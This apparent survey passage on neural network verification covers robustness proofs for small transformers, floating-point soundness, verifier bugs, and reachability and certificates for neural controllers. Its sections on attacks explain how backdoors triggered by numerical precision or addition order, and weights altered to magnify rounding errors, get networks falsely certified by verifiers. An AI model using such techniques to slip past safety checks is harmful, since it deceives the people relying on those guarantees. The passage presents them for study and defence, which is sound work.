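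In a separate test, GenBaB proved fewer properties for a larger network. The test used three networks from *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023), which introduced tighter softmax bounds. Each network has a single attention layer and reads handwritten digits. GenBaB proved 450 properties out of at most 463 that could be true for the smallest network, and 232 out of at most 482 for the largest.

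### From vectors to words

A language model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector that it looks up in a table. People usually want to know what happens when a word changes, but a verifier works with sets of vectors. Cordeiro and colleagues call this kind of mismatch the embedding gap.

Liu and colleagues tested ten models, including two versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. Their proofs cover every vector within a certain distance of one word's embedding. Nearly all of these vectors correspond to no word, and a proof covers a synonym only if the synonym's embedding lies within that distance.

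In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) make the balls large enough to contain the relevant words. One of their models reads census records written as sentences and predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The property to verify is that replacing gender-related words never changes the prediction. They first trained the embeddings to place such words close together, then kept the embeddings fixed while training the model. They surrounded the embedding of every word in a sentence with a ball and used zonotopes to find the largest radius for which the prediction provably stays the same. If the balls around the gender-related words contain all their replacements, the proof covers every combination of those replacements.

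They certified 90% of 50 sentences for a model with 8 transformer blocks but only 12% for one with 10 blocks, although both models were 88% accurate. The deeper model may treat the words differently, or the bounds may be too loose; the method can't distinguish between these explanations. For a model with three blocks that detects toxic comments, they certified 50%.

Moving the words together makes the proof easier, because the model receives almost the same numbers for "male" and "female". The result therefore doesn't carry over to a language model with ordinary embeddings. If only one word in a sentence can change and it has 50 possible replacements, running the model 50 times also settles the question, without any relaxation. The balls become useful when many words can change at once. With 20 words and five synonyms for each, there are 6²⁰ possible sentences, or more than three quadrillion.

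For large language models, research on word changes has turned to randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes the most common answer. A statistical calculation then shows, with a small chance of error, how far someone could change the prompt without changing that answer. *CluCERT* (2025) uses smoothing against synonym substitution. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it because it works with any model, whatever functions the model contains. The guarantee applies only to the most common answer across the copies, so it doesn't cover a model that answers each prompt once.

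## Real-number proofs and floating-point machines

The proofs described so far apply to an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and rounds after every operation. Its output therefore depends on the precision and the order of the operations, so a property can hold for the ideal network but fail for the deployed one.

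In single precision, the usual default in machine-learning libraries, a number has 24 significant binary digits. In double precision it has 53. Double precision can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, but the next number after that is 2⁵³ + 2. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 falls halfway between the two and rounds down to 2⁵³. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this to show that the value of a three-number sum can change with the order:

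(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

Every matrix multiplication consists of many sums. Processors split them up and add the pieces in parallel, so the order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. *TAO* (2025) also lists variations in scheduling and kernel fusion, in which software merges several steps into one.

The errors are usually tiny. For the two-neuron network, y ≤ 2 is true over the real numbers, but with no margin. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.25 × 2⁻²⁴, the two sums inside the ReLUs round to 1 + 2⁻²³ and 1 − 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. If the machine adds them in double precision, y is 2 + 2⁻²⁴ and the property fails. If it adds them in single precision, y rounds to 2 and the property holds. Errors of this size can't affect y ≤ 2.5, which has a margin of 0.5.

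But someone who controls the weights can make the errors as large as they like. Suppose they add the term 10·(1 − d) to y, where d = (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴. Over the real numbers and in double precision, d is 1, so the term is zero and y ≤ 2.5 is still true. In single precision, d is 0, so y rises by 10.

### Attacks on verified networks

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard published the first attack of this kind in 2021. Murray (2026) recounts in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that they looked for inputs whose distance from the decision boundary was almost exactly ε. Rounding can then change the answer within the distance that a complete verifier has declared safe. Szász and colleagues note that the attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions.

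In the same year, Zombori and colleagues built networks with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the network's answers when the input contains a trigger. Complete verifiers reported these networks as robust. The attack exploited rounding inside the verifier's mixed-integer solver, so verifiers that use only bound propagation were not vulnerable.

Szász and colleagues extended the problem to verifiers that handle their own rounding correctly. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact real-valued output, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can produce. The usual way to achieve theoretical soundness is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. For (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³, this gives an interval from 0 to 2, which contains the result for either order. But consider

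1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³.

When the terms are added from left to right, every step is exact, so the interval contains only 2. A machine that starts with 2⁵³ loses both ones to rounding and gets 0. Szász and colleagues prove that outward rounding covers the deployed result if the verifier follows the machine's exact order of operations, and that it can miss the result otherwise. For sums of constants, CROWN, DeepPoly and zonotopes reduce to interval arithmetic or something very close to it, so they have the same weakness. To compute exact bounds over all orders, a verifier must find the orders that give the smallest and largest results, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard.

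They tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits that was 98.11% accurate. They added backdoors that react to the machine running the classifier instead of the input, and an active backdoor reduced the accuracy to 0.11%. One kind of backdoor reacts to numerical precision and three react to the order of addition. They tried the latter three in eight deployments, which combined two software libraries (PyTorch and Flux), two types of processor (CPU and GPU) and two batch sizes (one and ten images). They then ran eight verifiers on 100 images each.

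| Backdoor reacts to | Active in | Verifiers that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | every run at the targeted precision | all eight |
| Order, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 deployments | none |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 | all eight |

With the easiest order backdoor, the PyTorch version on a graphics processor misclassified nearly every image when it received them one at a time, but classified them normally in batches of ten. DeepPoly, DeepZ and their two refined versions detected the harder backdoor, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since none of these methods guarantees detection. The hardest backdoor never became active in any deployment, so the verifiers' failure to detect it shows only that they give no guarantee.

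### How often rounding matters in ordinary networks

Murray looked for the same problem in networks that nobody had tampered with, testing a formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues that calculates in exact fractions. It certifies an image if the network's best score is far enough ahead of the others. Murray found certified images for which the single-precision network gave a different answer for a nearby image, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search through ordinary images found no failures at the distances people normally use for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3.

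Murray then altered the weights to add one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect at the output. This barely changes the network's output in exact arithmetic, but it magnifies the rounding errors about a million times. The altered digit classifier was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of the approved images. On two other data sets, the same change produced 204 and 370 false certificates. So for ordinary single-precision networks, the risk depends mostly on whether the supplier of the weights can be trusted.

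Rounding also matters for properties that hold or fail by a tiny margin, as the 2025 verification competition showed. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They had not seen this in earlier competitions. They therefore scored the results twice, once requiring a violation on the evaluation machine and once allowing a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance increased the number of incorrect results for five of the seven verifiers:

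| Verifier | Incorrect results, no tolerance | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN and nnenum had none under either rule. An incorrect result cost 150 points, whereas a correct one earned 10, so NeuralSAT lost 70 points overall and NNV fell behind nnenum. (SobolBox searches for counterexamples by sampling and doesn't claim to be sound.)

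In all of the additional errors, a verifier had reported a property as proved. Some of these proofs may still be correct for the ideal network. With a tolerance of one millionth, the point (1, 0) would count as a counterexample to y ≤ 2, even though that property is true. The tolerance prevents rounding from ruling out genuine counterexamples, but it can also penalise a correct proof.

Manino and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they translated 208 competition problems with known counterexamples into the programming language C. For two of the problems, none of the counterexamples worked in the translated network.

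### Bugs in the verifiers

A verifier can also be wrong because of an ordinary programming mistake, which is hard to notice if nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 competition, for example, Marabou reported proving every property in a set of vision transformer problems. No other verifier found a counterexample, and people learned only later that the result was unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, made a test for this by training networks to have hidden counterexamples. For each chosen input, they picked a random point near the edge of the allowed neighbourhood and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while classifying other points in the neighbourhood correctly, including points that attacks had found in the previous 300 rounds of training. They kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks then failed to find. The benchmark has 26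 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and a verifier has a bug if it claims to prove that a network classifies every point correctly in a neighbourhood containing one of them.

Three established verifiers made such claims:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT "proved" false properties of two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of an image with their averages. Both use a library called auto_LiRPA, which wrongly assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap. Its developers have since fixed the mistake.
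- The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" all ten false properties of one tanh network and 19 of 20 for two vision transformers. Its developers suspect the connection to the solver Gurobi, but the cause is unknown.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou returned no false results, though neither could run on the transformers. The shared bug makes agreement between α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT weaker evidence than agreement between two independent programs. The networks are also tiny, with 10 to 75 inputs, so passing the test doesn't rule out bugs that appear only in larger networks.

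### Including rounding in the bounds

Outward rounding adds little work, but to cover the deployed network, the verifier must account for the machine's order of operations, which is possible if that order is fixed. According to *TAO*, removing the variation between runs makes systems considerably slower and takes considerable engineering effort. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, because its rounding errors have known limits.

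Another bound holds for every order of addition. The error in adding n numbers is at most about (n − 1)·u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision and 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³, this gives 3 × 2⁻⁵³ × 2⁵⁴ = 6. The exact sum is 2, so the computed result must lie between −4 and 8. This interval includes the 0 that outward rounding missed, but it is much wider.

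Murray uses error bounds of this type to make Lipschitz certificates sound for floating-point networks. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance ε changes the output by at most L·ε. One such constant is the product of the layers' spectral norms. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For the two-neuron network, both layers have norm √2, so L = 2. At the input (1, 0), y is 2, which is 1 above the threshold for "high". The answer can't change as long as 2ε < 1, so the certificate covers every distance below 0.5.

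A floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant, since rounding can make its output jump between two inputs however close they are. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the ideal network and separately bounds the rounding error, both at the input and throughout its neighbourhood. The certificate then requires

lead > L·ε + rounding errors.

If the errors in the example add up to at most 10⁻⁶, the certified distance shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4999995.

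Murray compared this method with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors that includes rounding in its bounds. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly and each method certified:

| Images | Lipschitz, exact | Lipschitz, single precision | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.4 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
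| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.5 | 79.1 | 49.4 | 17.5 |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 36.0 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 3.0 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.4 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 52.1 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.3 | 70.1 | 54.5 | 0.7 |

The last column favors GPUPoly, because Murray modified the tool to count only part of the rounding. In its original single-precision mode, GPUPoly certified 90.5% of the digits and almost nothing on the other four sets. It adds a rounding allowance to each product, and these allowances build up as the network gets deeper and wider. The Lipschitz method also took only 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after up to 91 seconds of preparation per network, while GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics processor. But the networks had been trained to suit Lipschitz certificates, so the comparison may differ for other networks.

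The figures for the Lipschitz method also depend on an extra run of the network in double precision, which measures part of the rounding error instead of assuming the worst case. Without it, the result for colour photographs falls from 27.5% to 17.0%. The theory covers ReLU but not sigmoid or tanh, whose calculation involves rounding, and it doesn't cover fused operations or special hardware.

Both methods kept every certificate in double precision but certified nothing in half precision, which has 11 significant bits. At that precision, n·u is 1.5 for a sum of 3,072 terms, one for each input of a small colour photograph, so the error bound is larger than the numbers themselves. This is a serious limitation, because specialised hardware is often designed for 16-bit or even 8-bit formats.

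A mixed-integer program can also account for rounding by letting each calculated value differ from the exact one by a limited amount. FMIPVerify takes this approach, but Murray notes that its tests used images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels and networks about ten times smaller than those in the table.

### Verifying the program code

Another option is to translate the network into C and verify the program. The code fixes the precision and the order of operations, and general software verifiers already follow the rules of floating-point arithmetic, so they can detect errors that don't exist in the real-number version of the network. For example, the activation function SoftSign(x) = x/(|x| + 1) never decreases over the real numbers, but in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

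Manino and colleagues built a test set called NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to find out how well this works. It contains 912 problems, from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They know the right answers in advance, in some cases from trying every single-precision number in the input range. They ran eight software verifiers with the settings their developers had chosen for a software verification competition.

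On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Many also lacked full support for the standard mathematical library, but supplying explicit code for functions such as tanh did not visibly improve the results. Most of the tools had improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the release of an earlier version of the test set.

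For now, the method that models the computation most faithfully is the least able to handle whole networks. A proof about the C code also does not cover the same network running on a graphics processor that adds numbers in a different order.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can record its reasoning so that a small, separate program can check it. When the verifier finds a counterexample, the checker only has to run the network on that input, but a claim that no counterexample exists requires a longer record.

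The branch-and-bound proof of y ≤ 2.5 shows what this involves. In the part where neuron 1 is inactive, y equals f₂, the output of neuron 2. The verifier records three inequalities and a multiplier for each:

- 1 × (f₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1)
- ½ × (x₁ ≤ 1)
- ½ × (−x₂ ≤ 1)

When the checker adds them up, x₁ and x₂ cancel, which leaves f₂ ≤ 2. It also checks that no multiplier is negative, that each inequality is valid, and that the parts together cover the whole problem. It can do all this with exact fractions. The verifier can use fast floating-point arithmetic to find the multipliers, because a rounding error or a bug can at worst produce a record that the checker rejects.

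Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou in 2022, and Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer published *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* in 2025. Zhou, Shen and colleagues point out that Marabou-style proof production is tied to one verifier and can't be used to test the many others. Kaulen and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

The main drawback is the length of the record, since every part of the search needs its own multipliers. For the quadrotor problem, with its 1.1 billion subproblems, a full proof would need multipliers for hundreds of millions of parts. Exact arithmetic can also be slow. Tobler's certifier needed tens of hours to calculate the spectral norms for the colour-photograph network in exact fractions. Murray's version took 19.5 seconds by using double precision and tracking the rounding error. A proof assistant has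 checked the theory behind Murray's method, but not the Python program that implements it.

A checked proof removes the need to trust the verifier, but it still describes the network in exact real arithmetic. To cover the deployed network, the proof must show that the property holds by a margin larger than a separately proven bound on the rounding error.

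## Networks that control physical systems

A neural network that controls a physical system works in a loop. At regular intervals it takes the system's state x as input, for example the positions and speeds of two cars, and computes a control u, such as an acceleration. The control usually stays fixed until the next interval, while the state follows the differential equation ẋ = f(x, u), where ẋ is the rate at which x changes. The new state then becomes the network's next input. The properties to verify concern the system's whole trajectory, for example that the cars never come too close or that a drone reaches a certain height within five seconds.

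To prove such a property, a verifier can compute the reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in at a given time, from any allowed start. If this set never contains an unsafe state, the system is safe over the period the calculation covers. The exact set can rarely be computed, so the verifier encloses it in a simpler, larger set. It computes each enclosure from the previous one, so any excess carries over into later steps.

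A system with one state variable, ẋ = u, can be controlled by a network with two neurons, u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), whose output always equals −x. If the controller updates u every half second, the next state is x + u/2 = x/2, so the distance from zero halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. A verifier that tracks only an interval for each variable computes that u also lies between −1 and 1, but it does not record that u = −x, so it puts the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, its interval runs from about −58 to 58.

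Linear bounds on the network preserve the dependence of u on x. They bound u between −x − ½ and −x + ½, so the next state lies between −0.75 and 0.75, and the interval now shrinks by a quarter at every step. If the verifier splits the starting interval at zero, neither neuron can switch within either half, and the result is exact.

### The wrapping effect

Enclosures can also grow without a network in the loop. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) uses the equations x′ = y and y′ = −x, which rotate every point around the origin at a constant speed. A square with sides of 0.1 stays the same size as it rotates. After 45 degrees it stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times as long. If the verifier rotates this box by another 45 degrees and boxes it again, the sides grow by another factor of √2. After ten steps, they have grown from 0.1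 to 3.2. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

Smaller steps enlarge the box more over a full turn. Eight steps of 45 degrees enlarge it by a factor of 16, whereas 360 steps of one degree enlarge it by a factor of about 480. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) gives the general reason for linear systems. The width of the boxes grows as if every minus sign in the equations were a plus, so the boxes can grow exponentially even when every exact trajectory converges to a point.

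One remedy, due to Rudolf Lohner, is to keep the box in a coordinate system that turns with the set. Zhang and Yap used this method to cover the square to within 0.02 with 85 boxes at each of nine moments during a full turn, whereas the number of boxes they needed without it grew over time.

Turning the coordinates doesn't help if the set bends. Under the equations x′ = 0 and y′ = x², a straight line of starting points from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) becomes the curve y = x² after one unit of time. Boxes and zonotopes are convex, meaning they contain the straight line between any two of their points. Any convex set around the curve therefore contains (0, 1), the midpoint between the curve's two ends, which is far from the curve. Boxes can follow the curve closely only if there are many of them. Zhang and Yap needed 213 boxes for an accuracy of 0.3 and 46,421 for 0.02.

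### Taylor models, polynomial zonotopes and splitting

A Taylor model represents a curved set directly. It describes each state variable as a polynomial in time and the starting values, plus an interval that bounds the remaining error. In the last example, a point that starts at (a, 0) reaches (a, a²t) after time t, so the polynomials are exact and the error interval is zero.

Usually the polynomial is only an approximation, and the verifier has to prove that the error interval is wide enough. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) describes the standard check. For ẋ = x, with a starting value a between −1 and 1 and a step of 0.1, it works like this:

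1. Guess an enclosure, for instance a(1 + t + t²/2) with an error of at most 0.0002.
2. Put the guess into the right-hand side of the equation and integrate. The result is a(1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6) with an error of at most 0.1 × 0.0002 = 0.00002.
3. Compare the two. The extra term at³/6 is at most 0.000167, so the result differs from the guessed polynomial by at most 0.000187. This is less than 0.0002, so the result lies inside the guess.

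A theorem then guarantees that every true solution lies inside the guess too. If the comparison fails, the verifier can try a wider error interval or a shorter step.

Polynomial zonotopes do something similar by extending ordinary zonotopes to allow squares and products of the symbols, so the pair (a, a²) describes the curve exactly.

Both methods still lose accuracy when the starting set is large, because a polynomial of fixed degree fits worse over a wider range. The verifier can then split the starting set and follow each part separately. As with input splitting for a single network, the number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

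### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly comparison of verifiers for continuous and hybrid systems. In July 2026, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, published the results for systems with neural controllers. Four tools took part, on 12 benchmarks:

- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes.
- CROWN-Reach bounds the network with CROWN and α-CROWN and inserts these linear bounds into Taylor models of the physical system.
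- JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the physical system and zonotopes for the network.
- immrax uses intervals and polytopes (sets with flat sides), also with CROWN's bounds.

The systems have between 2 and 12 state variables. The controllers are small, with at most five hidden layers and fewer than a thousand neurons. The table gives the time in seconds for each proof. "Violated" means the tool found a trajectory that breaks the property, and a dash means the tool reported no result.

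| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| TORA (cart with a rotating weight), stay in bounds | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 | – | 65.6 |
| TORA, reach a goal (tanh / sigmoid) | 4 | 2.4 / 4.7 | 5.9 / 7.1 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3 | 8 cases, up to 0.2 each | 8 cases, up to 0.4 each | – | 4 cases, up to 0.02 each |
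| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | violated | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | not proved | 67.3 | – | 824.7 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | violated, 5.6 | violated, 1.2 | – | violated, 0.4 |
| Airplane | 12 | violated, 6.8 | violated, 6.1 | – | violated, 1.9 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | unclear | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | – | not proved |
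| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 411.6 | 134.9 | – | not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 32.6 | 7.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 227.2, smaller start | not proved | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | not proved | – | – | not proved |

The quadrotor results show how much the representation of the set matters. CORA needed half a minute, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the starting range of each of six variables to a hundredth of its width, which left a trillionth of the original volume.

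Nobody solved the original cart-pole problem, in which a cart has to balance a pole. CORA proved the property for starting ranges 40% as wide as the original ones. The network acts every 0.02 seconds and the property covers ten seconds, so errors can feed back 500 times, compared with 50 times for the quadrotor. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this high frequency makes the problem difficult.

The docking problem has also stayed open. The spacecraft's speed must never exceed a limit that rises with its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues blame the non-linearity of this property. But JuliaReach proved the same property when the starting velocities covered only half the range, so non-linearity can't be the whole explanation. The narrow margin between the starting speed and the limit probably matters too. In the full problem, the highest starting speed is 0.396 and the limit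 there can be as low as 0.403, so even a slightly loose enclosure crosses it. Halving the velocities lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198, which leaves more room.

immrax verified a slightly different system, in which the network updates its control continuously instead of at intervals. The single pendulum violates its property under continuous control but satisfies it with a fixed interval, so a proof for one version doesn't carry over to the other. (For attitude control, the report's results table lists a violation by immrax but its text describes a proof.)

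Sasaki and colleagues reused the benchmarks and hardware from 2025, and the list of solved problems has hardly changed since. The most notable progress was in JuliaReach's speed. For example, its proof for the double pendulum took 14 minutes instead of 40.

### Certificates for unlimited time

No proof in the competition covers more than 40 seconds of operation. A cruise control has to be safe however long the trip lasts, and computing reachable sets step by step can prove this only if the sets eventually stop changing or a later set lies inside an earlier one. A certificate proves safety without following the trajectory.

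A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at an equilibrium x*, a state it would never leave by itself. For a closed loop ẋ = f(x), with the controller already included in f, the conditions on a set S around x* are:

- V(x*) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in S;
- ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for every other x in S.

The left side of the last condition is the rate at which V changes along a trajectory, so V always falls. The trajectory must also stay in S. To ensure this, one can choose S to be the set where V ≤ c, with c small enough that S lies inside the region where the conditions hold. Since V falls, no trajectory can leave S. Every trajectory that starts in S then converges to x*, so S is part of the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the system converges to x*.

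A barrier certificate B proves safety instead of convergence. It must be at most 0 at every starting state and greater than 0 at every unsafe state, and it must be falling wherever B = 0. A trajectory would have to pass through B = 0 while rising to reach an unsafe state, which the last condition rules out. (With random disturbances, V or B can rise by chance, so the conditions have to concern expected values.)

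For a controller that acts in discrete steps, V must decrease at each step. In the one-variable example, V(x) = |x| works because the next state is x/2, so V falls by |x|/2. This V is itself a small network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the controller, the step x + u/2 and V combine into a single ReLU network that takes x as input and returns the change in V. The verifier only has to prove that this output is negative, and the proof holds for any number of steps.

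The change is exactly zero at the equilibrium, x = 0, so the margin becomes arbitrarily small nearby, and a verifier with any error in its bounds fails there. Leaving out a small region around the equilibrium avoids this, but the certificate then proves only that trajectories enter the region. The 2026 paper *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* also shows convergence inside the region, for an iron ball held up by a magnet. It uses dReal to check the Lyapunov conditions outside the region. Inside, the system behaves almost like a linear one, which converges if all the eigenvalues of its matrix have negative real parts. The largest real part here is about −7.5.

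### Learned Lyapunov functions

Finding V is often the hardest step, and a network can learn it together with the controller. Training doesn't have to guarantee a correct result, because the verifier checks it afterwards. If the verifier finds a state where V doesn't fall, that state can become a new training example.

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trains both networks for systems in continuous time. V ends in a sigmoid, so its values lie between 0 and 1, and the controller ends in a tanh, which keeps its output within the motor's limits. The first stage estimates the region of attraction by sampling points inside and outside the current estimate, and it widens the training region whenever successful trajectories pass beyond it. The second stage searches for counterexamples and trains on them.

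In continuous time, the verifier has to bound ∇V, the gradient of a network, as well as the network's output. Earlier work mostly used SMT solvers such as dReal for this. Li and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN with linear bounds for the derivatives of tanh and sigmoid. They report that it was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal on the systems they could verify. Their regions of attraction were 5 to 150,000 times larger in volume than those of earlier methods. Differences in volume grow quickly with the number of state variables, so with six variables, a region only 7.3 times as wide in each direction has about 150,000 times the volume.

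Another approach is to build some of the conditions into the network. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses architectures that make V positive away from the equilibrium for any weights, so the verifier doesn't have to check this condition. The verifier checks the other conditions with mixed-integer quadratic programs, which allow products of variables. The paper leaves systems with more state variables to future work.

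Verification remains the main obstacle to learning certificates, according to *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026). Interval bounds are often useless over large regions, and SMT solvers don't scale well. The paper proposes branch and bound with limits on V's higher derivatives to get tighter bounds on each part of the region. The 22-hour quadrotor proof by α,β-CROWN was a check of this kind, so verification can take a long time even with a fast verifier.

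### Reusing a safety proof: VerSAILLE and Mosaic

For some systems, engineers have already proved that a family of control strategies is safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reuses such proofs instead of learning a certificate. Differential dynamic logic is a logic for programs that mix discrete steps with differential equations. Engineers can use it to describe a control envelope, a rule that lists the allowed actions in each state, and to prove that the system stays safe for ever as long as every action comes from the envelope.

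The VerSAILLE method turns the envelope into a requirement on the network alone, that it choose an allowed action in every state covered by the safety proof. A network verifier can check this without solving any differential equation. If the network passes, the proof's guarantee for unlimited time carries over to it.

A simplified version of their cruise-control example shows what such a property looks like. Suppose a car is closing in on the car in front at v metres per second. It can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, and its network chooses a new action once per second. The car needs v²/10 metres of braking to stop closing in, so it may keep its speed for another second only if the gap is more than v + v²/10 metres, which is 20 metres at v = 10. Otherwise, the network has to brake.

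This condition contains v², but most network verifiers accept only linear properties. Teuber and colleagues built Mosaic to handle polynomial properties of ReLU networks:

1. It encloses each curve in the property between pieces of straight lines.
2. It divides the inputs into regions where the property has a simple logical form. For their aircraft study this gave about 19,000 queries, whereas plain rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion.
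3. A linear verifier, nnenum, checks each region. If it finds a counterexample, Mosaic extends it to the whole region with the same activation pattern.
4. An SMT solver checks whether this region contains a counterexample to the original polynomial property. Because the network is linear there, the solver only needs one variable for each of the network's inputs.

The last step makes Mosaic complete, since it removes the false alarms that the straight lines cause.

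The aircraft study is about vertical collision avoidance. The networks advise a pilot to climb or descend so that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Each network corresponds to one piece of previous advice and has 270 ReLU neurons in six layers. Teuber and colleagues checked eight of the networks against a published envelope, assuming the other aircraft was in level flight and up to 40 seconds away. They left out the advice "clear of conflict".

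Two of the eight networks, "do not climb" and "do not descend", passed after about 20 minutes each. The proof for "do not climb" needed the SMT solver because the straight-line approximation alone gave false counterexamples. The other six networks failed. For each, Mosaic took 3.7 to 5.5 hours and listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions with counterexamples. In one counterexample, the network first advises the pilot to climb and then to descend, and the aircraft come too close six seconds later.

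This example is a genuine failure, though an envelope may also forbid harmless actions. The two successful proofs don't show that the whole system is safe, because each new piece of advice determines which network acts next, and that may be one of the six that failed. When the other aircraft was climbing or descending, Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed.

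The competition's version of this problem is much narrower. It covers ten one-second steps from starting altitudes within a four-foot range, and the tools fix how the pilot responds to each piece of advice instead of allowing every permitted response. Mosaic's proofs cover the full range of altitudes and climb rates, but they require someone to have already proved a suitable envelope.

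## Systems that evolve at random

The reachable sets and certificates described so far assume that the current state and the control determine the next state. If gusts of wind or other disturbances are random, a verifier can instead use a model of the randomness to prove an upper limit on the probability of failure.

### Markov chains and Markov decision processes

A Markov chain consists of states and, for each state, fixed probabilities of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and not on how the system got there. Suppose a robot is trying to dock with a charger. Each attempt damages the robot with probability 0.01 and succeeds with probability 0.19. Otherwise, the robot tries again. If p is the probability that it is ever damaged, then

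p = 0.01 + 0.8p,

because after an unsuccessful attempt the robot is back where it started. The solution is p = 0.01/0.20 = 0.05.

A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM or Storm, sets up one such equation per state. It gives failure states probability 1. It then follows the possible moves to find the states from which failure is impossible and gives them probability 0. For any other state, the probability of ever failing is the average of the next states' probabilities, weighted by how likely each move is. These linear equations have exactly one solution. Without the search for zeros, a state that only leads back to itself would have the equation x = x, which any number solves.

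A Markov decision process adds choices. As Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, define it, it has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action, and a distribution over starting states. A rule for choosing actions is a policy. Suppose the robot can also dock slowly, which damages it with probability 0.002 and succeeds with probability 0.018 per attempt. Each slow attempt is five times safer, but the robot needs ten times as many, so its total risk is 0.002/0.020 = 0.1. The equation becomes

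p = max(0.01 + 0.8p, 0.002 + 0.98p),

and its solution is 0.1. The maximum is the right choice if the verifier doesn't know who will choose the actions. If the designer chooses, the minimum applies and the answer is 0.05.

The verifier can handle a neural network policy of any size by running it once in every state and recording the action, which leaves an ordinary Markov chain. However, most physical systems have too many states for this to be practical.

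### When value iteration stops too early

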